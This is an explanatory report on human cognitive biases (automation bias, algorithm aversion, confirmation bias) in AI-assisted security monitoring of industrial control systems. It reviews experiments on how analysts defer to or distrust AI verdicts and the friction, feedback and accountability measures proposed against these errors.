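# Cognitive Bias in AI-Assisted Security for Industrial Control Systems, and the Design Measures Proposed Against It

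## What does an AI-assisted alert ask a person in an industrial plant to decide?

Companies that run power stations, water works and factories increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect cyberattacks on the computers that control their machinery. The software flags suspicious activity, ranks it and suggests whether it is an attack, and a person then decides what to do. Cognitive bias in this setting means a systematic error in how that person uses the software's output: relying on it too much, dismissing it after a few mistakes, or noticing mainly the evidence that fits an existing belief. Vendors and government agencies have proposed design measures against these errors, including deliberate delays, feedback on past decisions and assigning responsibility to named people. Most of the relevant experiments were done in office IT security or in other fields, so their results need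 care when applied to a plant.

### Operational technology and its priorities

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT, along with industrial control systems. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, including its controllers, operator screens and networks. However, *Cyber security of OT networks* (Kumar and Vardhan, 2025) treats OT and ICS as synonyms.

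The programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a stored program, handles most of the direct control of equipment. As Kumar and Vardhan explain, a PLC continuously repeats a cycle that typically takes milliseconds. It reads its inputs, runs its program on them and sends the results to its outputs. An input might be a level sensor in a tank, and an output might be the motor of a pump. Engineers write the program on a separate computer, called the engineering workstation, and upload it to the controller. They often use ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram for electrical relays. Suppose the program stops a pump when the tank that feeds it runs low. Uploading a version without that instruction changes how the pump is controlled from the next cycle onwards, even though the wiring stays the same.

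Office IT security traditionally aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, but in a plant the order of importance usually changes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) starts from the performance, reliability and safety requirements of OT, and LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), which summarise the guide, put availability first, ahead of confidentiality. Nozomi Networks, a vendor of OT security products, gives much the same ranking in *In 2026, AI-Powered Cybersecurity for OT & IoT Is Table Stakes*: uptime, safety and reliability.

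OT often runs around the clock, and a valve that opens at the wrong moment can injure someone. An office can take a suspicious laptop off the network and return it the next morning, but cutting off a suspicious controller in a plant may halt production or leave a process running with nobody able to control it. Secrecy still has some value, since competitors would like to see a recipe and attackers a network plan, but a plant manager will rarely stop a process to protect either.

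### The 02:10 case

In an invented case, an engineering workstation writes new logic at 02:10 to a PLC that controls a pump. The account is valid and the password is correct. The plant's monitoring software raises an alert, and next to it the AI tool displays a verdict, meaning its stated judgement of the alert, which reads "benign, 94%, matches maintenance pattern". The night-shift analyst has to decide whether an engineer is repairing something or an intruder is using an engineer's password.

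Both sabotage and human error have precedents. Cox-Robinson (2023), in *OT Insider Threats*, describes the sewage spill in Maroochy Shire, Australia, where a malicious insider manipulated the control systems. In 2021, the target chemical levels for drinking water changed at the Oldsmar water facility in Florida. Many people suspected an attack, but the cause appears to have been human error.

Cox-Robinson also describes a real event similar to the invented one. An engineering workstation sent a reprogram command to a PLC controlling a pump. The detection software flagged the command as unusual because of its source, destination, timing and content, and produced a summary in plain English. Cox-Robinson, a product director at Darktrace, which sells the software, does not say who sent the command or whether it was an attack. The invented tool instead leans towards "benign", which gives the analyst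 a reason to do nothing.

### From network traffic to a verdict

The alert begins with monitoring software that reads the traffic on the plant's network. Some tools also read sensor values from the historian, a database that stores each measurement with its time. The traffic consists of packets in industrial protocols such as Modbus, which most analysts with an IT background cannot read unaided. IIoT World, an industrial technology site, reports that Rashi Sharma of Panasonic's R&D centre in Singapore presented PAIEL, a system intended to help them. It looks up the relevant part of the protocol standard and gives it to a large language model together with the intercepted packet. The model then turns the packet into a sentence, for example that a command sets an air-conditioning unit to 100 degrees Celsius. In the 02:10 case, the analyst would learn from such a translation that somebody is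 replacing the pump's program, but not why, because the packet does not contain the reason.

Detection comes next and works in one of two ways. Signature detection compares activity with the traces of known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each device and user, then reports departures from it. Signature detection would probably find nothing at 02:10, because the login is valid, the workstation belongs to the plant and the command is one engineers use. Security specialists call this "living off the land", which means attacking with a plant's own legitimate tools and accounts so that little looks abnormal.

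Darktrace's *Rethinking Signature-Based Detection for Power Utility Cybersecurity* (2025) acknowledges that signatures still help against common IT malware, but argues that they fail against insider misuse and malware custom-built for grid operations. Its further claim that signatures are a poor return on investment calls for some caution, because Darktrace sells anomaly detection. The technical argument is sound, since a signature can only match something a defender has already seen and described. However, anomaly detection measures how unusual an event is, and many unusual events in a plant are harmless, such as an emergency repair, an annual overhaul, or a new contractor's first night.

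The alert then reaches the systems that serve the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for cyberattacks and investigates alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on what AI does there. Filtering removes alerts that are very likely harmless before an analyst sees them. Prioritisation ranks the rest, and correlation groups those that seem to belong to one incident. Generative AI can help at any stage, for instance by writing a summary. SOCs use these methods to handle the volume of events and alerts. Practitioner reports in the survey describe large companies whose systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day and produce hundreds to thousands of alerts per shift. These figures come from enterprise networks, and those for a single plant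 may be quite different.

By the time the analyst sees the 02:10 alert, software has already made several judgements about it. A stricter filter would have removed it. A ranking model that relies on the "benign" verdict would place it far down the queue, where the analyst may never reach it. Ndichu and colleagues measure this outcome with the uninvestigated rate, the share of all alerts on which nobody makes a decision.

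Some products also propose a response. Darktrace's *Introducing Darktrace MCP* (2026) describes a workflow in which an AI assistant presents untriaged alerts one at a time, summarises each and suggests a next step, which the analyst confirms or changes. This is convenient, but it means the analyst starts from a finished answer and has to find a reason to disagree with it.

### The analyst, the operator and the engineer

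*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of about fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, describes first-line work. Analysts reviewed alerts, gathered evidence from security tools and logs, decided whether the activity was benign or needed escalation, and recorded the result in a ticket. They used formal procedures but also relied on local knowledge of the university's systems, its users and recurring alerts.

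The basic steps should also apply in a plant, but the local knowledge is harder to get because people outside the SOC hold much of it. The operator runs the physical process from a control room. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes that job as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and taking control actions. A control engineer, who may be an outside contractor, knows the PLC's logic.

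The same division separates alerts from alarms. An alert is a security notice for the analyst, and an alarm is a process notice for the operator, such as a high-temperature warning. At 02:10 the analyst has an alert, but the operator may well have no alarm, because the pump is still behaving as it did a minute earlier. The analyst can see which account sent the command, while the operator can see flow and pressure and may know whether anyone booked work for the night. Only the engineer can easily compare the new logic with the old and explain the difference.

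Darktrace blames slow responses to OT incidents on a lack of shared context between SOC analysts and plant engineers. The claim comes from a product announcement, but it fits the way the work is divided. For the 02:10 alert, the most useful evidence may be held by someone who could be reached by telephone but doesn't know that anyone needs it.

### Four choices and what they cost

The analyst can close the alert, investigate it further from the SOC, call the plant, or isolate the workstation or the PLC from the network. The downside of each choice depends on a fact the analyst does not yet have.

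| Choice | If an engineer made the change | If an intruder made the change |
|---|---|---|
| Close the alert | The right decision, at almost no cost | The new logic stays in the PLC. Damage, injury or lost production may follow, and the ticket records a harmless event |
| Investigate from the SOC | Some of the analyst's time, while other alerts wait | The intruder gains time, and the logs may show only a valid login |
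| Telephone the plant | A few minutes for two people, and some goodwill if it happens every night | A good chance of catching the change early, if the person who answers knows the work schedule or can check the PLC |
| Isolate the equipment | An interrupted repair, possibly a halted process or a new hazard | The intruder can send no more commands, but the PLC keeps running the new logic until someone restores the old version |

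Isolation can be the most expensive option in a plant, even though it looks cautious to someone trained in office security, and it does not undo the change. Darktrace describes a team without AI support that checks logs by hand, asks operators about recent changes and concludes after a day that some traffic was unexpected. The team then stops production in a small OT network, updates its firewall rules and resets every device that the suspect machine could have affected. Darktrace uses this scenario as the "before" case in a sales pitch, so it may well have chosen the details for effect, but the scenario does illustrate how a plant can lose production after an intruder has already had a day to act.

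A little arithmetic shows why the verdict alone cannot settle the choice. Take the 94% at face value, so that the chance of an attack is 6%. Let L be the loss that a timely response would prevent if there is an attack, and c the cost of the response. On average, responding is better than closing the alert when

0.06 × L > c,

that is, when L is more than about 17 times c. A telephone call that costs $50 in staff time is worthwhile if it could prevent a loss of more than about $830. An isolation that costs $50,000 in lost production needs a preventable loss of more than about $830,000. (The sums are invented, and the formula assumes that the response works completely.) The same verdict can therefore justify a call and rule out a shutdown. It can also justify closing the alert at once, if the PLC controls nothing that matters.

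The verdict contains neither L nor c. To estimate them, someone has to know what the pump does, what happens if it fails, and how disruptive a stoppage would be that night. The tool's output is a possible cause of the event, but the analyst has to decide what to do about it. Analysts can easily treat the suggested cause as settling that decision, particularly late at night.

### Errors by the software and errors by the person

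A false positive occurs when the system classifies a harmless event as malicious. In the 02:10 case, a verdict of "malicious" would be a false positive if the change was a planned repair. A false negative occurs when the system classifies a real attack as harmless or fails to detect it. A verdict of "benign" would be a false negative if an intruder wrote the new logic.

Ndichu and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of harmless alerts that are labeled "malicious". This is easy to confuse with the share of "malicious" labels that are wrong, which can be far higher because real attacks are rare among alerts.

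The terms for bias describe what the person does with the system's output.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of omission and commission. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the analyst reads "benign", never asks whether anyone booked work on the pump, and overlooks an intrusion. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, lists a similar risk for operators. A commission error means acting wrongly because of the system's output. If the verdict had been "malicious, 94%", the analyst might have isolated the PLC in the middle of a legitimate repair. The boundary is not entirely sharp, since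 closing an alert is also an action, but "omission" still seems the better word for the first example because the harm comes from a check that nobody made.

Algorithm aversion is distrust of an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than people. Over the past year, the tool has been right more often than the analyst. But she saw it mislabel two routine updates last week, so tonight she ignores its assessment and isolates the PLC on a hunch.

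Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits what a person already believes. The analyst already assumes that night-time changes are maintenance, finds a contractor's visit in this week's calendar and stops looking without checking whether the visit involved this pump.

Reliance on the tool is a bias when the analyst checks less than the stakes and the available evidence call for, so none of these labels can be assigned from the outcome alone. An analyst who closes the alert after a reasonable check may still be wrong, while closing it without looking will usually be right if the tool is reliable. This makes the bias hard to measure in a working SOC, where a correct decision leaves the same closed ticket whether or not the analyst was careful.

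### The proposal at S4x26

At S4x26, Nicole Carignan, a senior vice president at Darktrace responsible for security and AI strategy, named algorithm aversion, automation bias and confirmation bias as recurring problems across OT security operations, according to IIoT World, which attended. *S4x26 Day 1 Recap* (Toll, 2026) describes the event as a four-day OT security conference in Miami Beach, designed for practitioners and not as a vendor showcase.

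She defines confirmation bias more narrowly than the general definition does, as analysts favouring AI findings that match known attack patterns and missing new techniques. Her main example is living off the land. The same mistake can also happen when a finding matches a familiar pattern of maintenance, as in the 02:10 case.

The remedy IIoT World reports is to build friction, feedback loops and accountability into detection systems. Friction is a deliberate step, delay or question that makes a person think before accepting an AI output. For the 02:10 alert, the software might refuse to close the ticket until the analyst enters a work-order number. A feedback loop returns the true outcome of past decisions to the people and models that made them. Here, the control engineer might confirm or deny the change the next morning, and the answer would go back to both the analyst and the tool. Accountability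 means a named person or body is expected to justify a decision to someone else, so the ticket might carry the name of whoever accepted the verdict. The article gives less detail than this, and these examples show only one way to apply its proposals. The article also calls for formal human oversight and a systematic review of what the tools miss.

Darktrace sells detection systems, including ones for OT, so it has an interest in how customers think about trusting AI. It benefits from calling distrust of a model a bias, but less from warning customers not to accept the output unchecked, which counts somewhat in the proposal's favour. The article cites no experiment, no figure for how often the biases occur in plants, and no example of a plant that has tried the remedies. IIoT World discloses that it used AI tools to help summarise and organise the material and that its editors reviewed the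 result, so the exact wording may not be Carignan's. Neither Darktrace nor the conference seems to have released slides or a recording that would settle this.

The article's main text claims that organisations cannot train these biases away, but its question-and-answer section claims only that organisations should not rely on training alone, and attributes this to "Darktrace research" without naming any. The first claim is much stronger and would need evidence that training fails.

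Margaret Cunningham, a Darktrace vice president with a doctorate in applied experimental psychology, offers a talk on OT security that will explain how detection systems and workflows can support or hinder human performance, according to the abstract on Sessionize's *Margaret Cunningham* page. In TechNadu's interview *Why Security Teams Should Expect Failure Before They Expect Prevention*, Carignan, also of Darktrace, argues that defenders underestimate attacks that use legitimate access, because the account or tool involved may have permission to do what it is doing. She also warns that AI creates a new burden if analysts must validate every finding without understanding how the system reached it.

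That warning is in some tension with the call for friction, which deliberately adds checking work. Asking a question on every alert would slow down the whole queue. If only the alerts that the AI rates as dangerous carried a question, the 02:10 change would go through without one. IIoT World's account does not specify which alerts should carry the extra step.

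## Why do analysts trust AI verdicts too much or too little, and how strong is the effect?

Psychologists studied over-reliance on automation in aircraft cockpits well before security teams had AI tools, and the usual explanations come from that work. These explanations concern where people direct their attention, how much effort a check takes, and what people saw the tool do when they first used it. Measurements from security work are recent and few. The most careful one concerns phishing emails in an office, a setting quite different from industrial control.

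### Attention, effort and first impressions

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Their model explains both through attention, though researchers had usually treated them separately. Complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

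A night-shift analyst has other alerts waiting and tickets to write. If the tool's verdicts have been right for weeks, the time needed to re-examine one seems better spent on other work. Moving attention elsewhere is reasonable on almost every night, so it is hard to avoid on the night when the verdict is wrong. A better tool can therefore lead to worse checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

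Checking a verdict also takes more effort than accepting it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised instrument displays. Their paper, *Automation Bias*, traces automation-bias errors to the use of automated cues as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the 02:10 case, the analyst can read "benign, 94%" in a second, but she may have to wake a control engineer to check it.

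An analyst who acts on a wrong verdict may never have looked at the other evidence. Skitka calls this a "short-circuited analysis" in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Or the analyst may have seen that the evidence conflicted with the tool's output and given the tool more weight anyway. Requiring analysts to open the engineering log would help in the first case, but probably not in the second.

First impressions matter because new users have little else to judge a tool by, and their early habits limit what they later learn about it. An analyst who closes every "benign" alert unread won't find out which verdicts were wrong unless an attack later becomes obvious. One who distrusts the tool and turns off or skips its warnings rarely learns how often it was right.

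### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka's report describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which needed constant attention. Meanwhile, they watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

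On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students who never had an aid missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Subtracting Skitka's figures shows that they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid was worth having if every event matters equally, but in a plant the few events on which it fails could include the only attack of the year.

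The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Yet they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Surveys of how much analysts trust their tool may therefore be a poor measure of whether they check it. The size of the effect is harder to generalize to analysts, because the students were earning course credit at an unfamiliar task, and the aid gave orders without explanation or supporting evidence.

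### A randomised trial with phishing emails

The closest thing to a direct measurement in security work is Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts from outside the company reviewed emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. Phishing emails are fraudulent messages that try to steal passwords or deliver malware. Each analyst judged 25 emails as malicious or non-malicious and could not change an answer later. For each email, analysts had a folder with screenshots, the message text, pictures of the linked pages and cleaned copies of any attachments.

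Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- Control (52 analysts) received the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- Aware (56 analysts) saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent on each email and could read a short explanation. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first.
- Blind (59 analysts) received the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an AI had sorted them.

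The agent had made no mistakes on the original collection of 93 emails, so Bono added some. He reversed the verdict on certain emails and attached the explanation from a similar email. For example, a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained four attacks and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one attack wrongly labelled "non-malicious", and one harmless email wrongly labelled "malicious". Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "non-malicious" verdicts were correct, which were the actual rates in each queue.

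The table shows the share of analysts whose answer matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts reached the same answer unaided. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the verdicts made no difference.

| Email and verdict | Aware group | Control group | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 0.367 |
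| Harmless, correctly called benign | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 0.568 |
| Attack, wrongly called benign | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw a wrong "benign" verdict made far more omission errors, missing the attack in 46% of cases, compared with 17% for the control group. A wrong "malicious" verdict had no statistically significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept the agent's malicious verdicts without checking them.

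The evidence on commission errors is limited because each analyst saw only one email with a false "malicious" verdict. The comparison rests on about 30 of 56 people in one group and 25 of 52 in the other, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap is −13 to 25 percentage points. The trial therefore failed to detect commission errors caused by the AI, but it was too small to rule out a substantial number of them. For the missed attacks, the same method gives an interval of about 12 to 46 points, so that effect is clearly real, although its size is uncertain.

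The order of the emails further complicates the result. Unlike the control group, the Aware group saw the verdicts and reached the "benign" emails last, when people may have been tired or in a hurry. The Blind group had the same kind of order without the verdicts, so comparing the Aware and Blind groups would isolate the effect of the verdicts. Bono's published table compares the Aware group only with the control group.

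The evidence on attention has the same problem. Analysts in the Aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group did, and about 24% less on each harmless one, although the second difference was not statistically significant. (Bono's table gives the times per email in seconds, but they fit the totals only if they are minutes, about 2.8 versus 1.9 for a malicious email.) This pattern fits the idea that analysts shift their attention away from emails the tool has cleared, but the malicious emails mostly came first in the Aware group's queue, and people are often slower at the start of an unfamiliar task.

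Bono works for Microsoft and was testing its product. He removed 13 responses with scores below 40%, though he reports that this did not change the results qualitatively. His headline figure, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, assumes that they review only the emails the agent called malicious. He estimates that 83% of that gain comes from the shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. Bono uses the 46% miss rate to argue for closing "benign" emails without human review, which the product already does.

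The trial differed from work in a plant in several ways. All the evidence was in one folder, and each email could be judged by itself. One email in five was an attack, a far higher share than a plant's analysts are likely to see, and wrong answers harmed nobody.

### Is this bias or good sense?

Deferring to a tool that is right 95% of the time might simply be sensible. Bono's figures allow a rough test, though he does not carry it out himself. Take the 20 emails in each queue that the agent called benign, of which 19 were harmless and one was an attack. Seeing the verdicts raised correct clearances by 21 percentage points and missed attacks by 29, so for every 20 such emails:

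gain = 19 × 0.21 = 3.99 more harmless emails correctly cleared

loss = 1 × 0.29 = 0.29 more attacks missed

Dividing 3.99 by 0.29 gives about 14, so deferring to the AI is worthwhile unless one missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms. Uncertainty about the 29-point effect alone means this break-even figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 32.

The trial's rules made a missed attack count for much less than that. Analysts earned four points for each attack they identified and one for each harmless email they cleared, and their pay depended on how they ranked on accuracy and speed combined. Someone who accepted every "benign" verdict on these 20 emails without reading anything would have scored 19 points, compared with averages of about 18.5 for the Aware group and 15.7 for the control group. Analysts who wanted the money had no reason to defer less than they did,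 and if anything they deferred slightly too little.

Signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to give one answer, makes a related point. It measures ability with

d′ = z(share of harmless emails cleared) − z(share of attacks cleared),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For the Aware group, this gives z(0.86) − z(0.46), or about 1.2. For the control group, it gives z(0.65) − z(0.17), or about 1.3. These are group averages with a single attack per person, so the difference between 1.2 and 1.3 means little. The analysts seem to have remained about as good at telling attacks from harmless emails, but they needed stronger evidence before they would call something an attack. A careful reasoner would make the same adjustment after learning that 95% of "benign" verdicts are correct.

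How far it makes sense to adjust depends on the cost of a miss, and in a plant the cost can be very different. If q is the share of "benign" verdicts that are wrong, the break-even ratio is

0.21 × (1 − q) / (0.29 × q).

For the 94% shown at 02:10, q is 6% and the ratio is about 11. A ruined pump is a far greater loss than 11 telephone calls, so an analyst who only has to call the plant should not defer as readily as people did in Bono's trial. If checking means stopping production, however, 11 stoppages could cost more than the pump. For a tool whose "benign" verdicts are wrong only 1% of the time, the ratio rises to about 72, assuming that people defer to a better tool to the same extent. They may well check it less.

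Analysts also gain less from following the AI when they know the plant well, because they make fewer mistakes without it. Bono's control group wrongly called 35% of the harmless emails malicious. Suppose a plant's analysts make that mistake on only 5% of harmless alerts, because they know the site and its maintenance schedule. The AI's verdicts could then raise the share of harmless alerts they clear correctly by at most five percentage points, and the break-even ratio would fall to about three if the other figures stayed the same.

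The behaviour Bono recorded was reasonable for people sorting emails under his payment rules, but it would count as automation bias in someone guarding dangerous equipment. The trial did not test whether analysts would check more when the stakes are higher, because the rewards were the same for everyone.

### When trust settles early

Bono tried to remove the effect of first impressions by telling the Aware group how accurate the agent was. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) set out to study those impressions directly. Participants worked through a series of alerts in a simulated SOC, with an AI tool that recommended a priority and severity for each. Some alerts were clearly harmless or clearly malicious, and others were borderline or deliberately misleading. The researchers logged every decision, its timing and each departure from the AI's recommendation,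 and periodically asked participants to explain their reasoning.

Participants tended to develop one of two habits. Some accepted more and more of the recommendations, decided faster, and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others, after a misleading recommendation early in the session, kept checking and overriding the tool even when it was performing well. A few people switched between the two approaches depending on how critical or ambiguous an alert seemed. Once one habit became dominant, it tended to last, and Malamas and Koutras describe trust as becoming "locked in". A serious failure could still change people's behaviour, but a gradual improvement in accuracy had much less effect. The wording and prominence of the recommendations also influenced how people responded, which is relevant to how tools should display confidence.

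This would matter in a plant if it held there. Analysts' first weeks with an anomaly detector could be full of false alerts if the company installs it just before its annual overhaul. If they then override the tool for the following year, better accuracy alone may not regain their trust.

The evidence for lock-in is weak, though. Malamas and Koutras do not state how many people took part, and they report no statistical tests or effect sizes. Not all of the participants were professional analysts. Faster decisions could reflect practice with the interface as well as growing trust. It is also unclear how the paper can compare people who met an early error with people who did not, since everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. Some participants may have failed to notice the error, but then the two groups may have differed in skill from the start. The idea is plausible but still needs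 a proper test.

### Advice from an AI, or from a person?

Distrust can also begin before the tool has made any mistake. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues gave 57 master's students eight threat reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. Each report ended with a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either a human expert or an AI. The students tended to disagree more with the recommendation when they believed it came from an AI.

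Algorithm aversion usually appears after people see an algorithm make a mistake, but here labelling the recommendation as AI was enough. Expertise in machine learning had no effect, while students with more security expertise tended to agree with the recommendation. When van Gerwen and colleagues asked how biased each source seemed, the ratings for humans and AI were statistically equivalent, yet students followed the AI less. People's opinions of a source were also a poor guide to whether they followed its advice in Skitka's study, but in the opposite direction. Those students rated their aid below its true reliability and followed it anyway.

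The students were reading reports at their own desks, and van Gerwen and colleagues say that experiments with experienced professionals are needed before the results can be generalised. The task also differed considerably from alert triage, because an analyst reading a written report has time to form an opinion of its argument, while a short verdict on an alert gives very little reasoning to assess.

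In a smaller study of large language models (LLMs), Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups of master's students with a background in security. Eleven students worked alone, and 10 could use any LLM. The tasks covered phishing, passwords, suspicious logins and the choice of defences. The LLM group did better on the easy and medium tasks. In that group, 88% recognised one legitimate email as harmless, against 18% of the students working alone.

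Results on the hard tasks were mixed. Several students with an LLM chose the wrong defence on one question, and they often recommended redundancy (spare systems) against attacks that it does little to stop. Pekaric and colleagues see a risk of over-reliance here, because a fluent answer can hide a lack of understanding. But they did not plant any wrong advice, so they could not measure how often students followed it. The students may have found those questions difficult. Some also chose not to use the LLM on demanding tasks such as interpreting a series of suspicious events, even though those who used it there tended to give better answers. The group may therefore have relied on the LLM too much on some tasks and too little on others.

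Pekaric and colleagues also found that students who scored higher on a questionnaire about recovering from stress did better, especially in the LLM group. That group had 10 people and the other group was made up of different people, so the result at most justifies a larger study.

### Cadets and members of the public

Outside security work, Kahn and colleagues measured over-trust and distrust on the same task at the West Point military academy. In 2025, 236 cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each image. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done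 the same exercise in nine countries in 2022.

Across all the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. These trials include those where the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for individual differences. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

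The figures for distrust are much higher, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. There is reason to doubt this, because the paper's table seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the text describes a filter for advice that contradicted it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice before any such filter, and the table has 516. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI confirm it and left the answer alone would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer, but the problem may be larger than they suggest.

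The difference in over-trust is better supported, though its cause is unclear. The cadets had more training in AI and military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues favour this explanation but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52%, and people who know the answer have less reason to change it. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but cannot adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots gave many people their first direct experience of an AI being wrong.

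Wrong advice may influence SOC analysts more than it influenced the cadets, who had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived. An analyst usually sees the verdict next to the alert, before forming a view. The experiment also tested only commission errors, not omission errors.

### Why the same person can do both

Medical research offers a more precise way to describe how much people move towards advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, discuss a measure called the weight of advice:

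weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a doctor first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are cancerous, an AI suggests 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%, the doctor has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it completely. In earlier research, people gave outside advice an average weight of about 0.3. In a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI, the weight was about 0.54.

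In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates on 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a judgement the expert had got right alone. Other medical studies have found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is not directly comparable with Bono's 46%, which covers only emails that the AI had wrongly called "benign". Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made them worse, as the experts gave more weight to the AI and ended up further from the truth. Something similar might happen in a SOC with a long queue, though an estimate on a scale leaves more room for small shifts than a choice between "malicious" and "benign".

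Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues connect this to Lee and Moray's older finding that people weigh their trust in an automated system against their confidence in themselves. This may best explain why over-trust and distrust both appear, sometimes in the same person, since self-confidence can change from one alert to the next while trust in the tool may change slowly.

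An analyst with an IT background probably knows what a suspicious login looks like, so she may dismiss the AI's verdict on one even when the AI is right. She cannot read ladder logic, so she may accept the AI's verdict on a changed pump program without checking it. In each case she relies on whichever source she feels surer of, which may be the wrong one. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

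Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts in Bono's trial also trusted them both too much and too little, though the effect was milder. They accepted 46% of the wrong "benign" verdicts and overruled 14% of the correct ones. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes might reduce the first figure but could easily raise the second, because it wouldn't help analysts decide which verdicts to doubt.

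## Why are these errors harder to catch in a plant than in an office network?

An office security team sees real attacks often enough to learn from some of its mistakes. Phishing emails keep arriving, and a missed one may soon show up as a stolen account. A plant can go for years without an attack. If the analyst at 02:10 wrongly accepts a "benign" verdict, the only visible result may be a pump that breaks down a month later, and pumps also break down for ordinary reasons.

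### One true alert in 3,800

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 time windows of plant data a day, and one window a year contains an attack. The detector flags 95% of attack windows and 0.1% of harmless ones. (These figures are invented.) In a year, this gives:

false alerts = 10,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 3,650, or 10 a day

true alerts = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Only about one alert in 3,800 is real. An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 950 (0.95 / 0.001), but the base rate, the share of examined events that are real attacks, is one in 3.65 million. Judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the base rate is the base-rate fallacy. Ndichu and colleagues cite earlier work that applied this idea to intrusion detection. For even one alert in ten to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 400.

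These alerts are benign 99.97% of the time, so a tool that labeled every one benign without examining it would almost always be right but would miss every attack. If five analysts share the alerts equally, each sees a real attack about once in five years. An analyst who closed every alert unread for a year would therefore have roughly a four-in-five chance of making no mistakes.

The 02:10 verdict implies a 6% chance of an attack, which is more than 200 times the average for an alert in this example, but an analyst could easily read the displayed 94% as reassurance.

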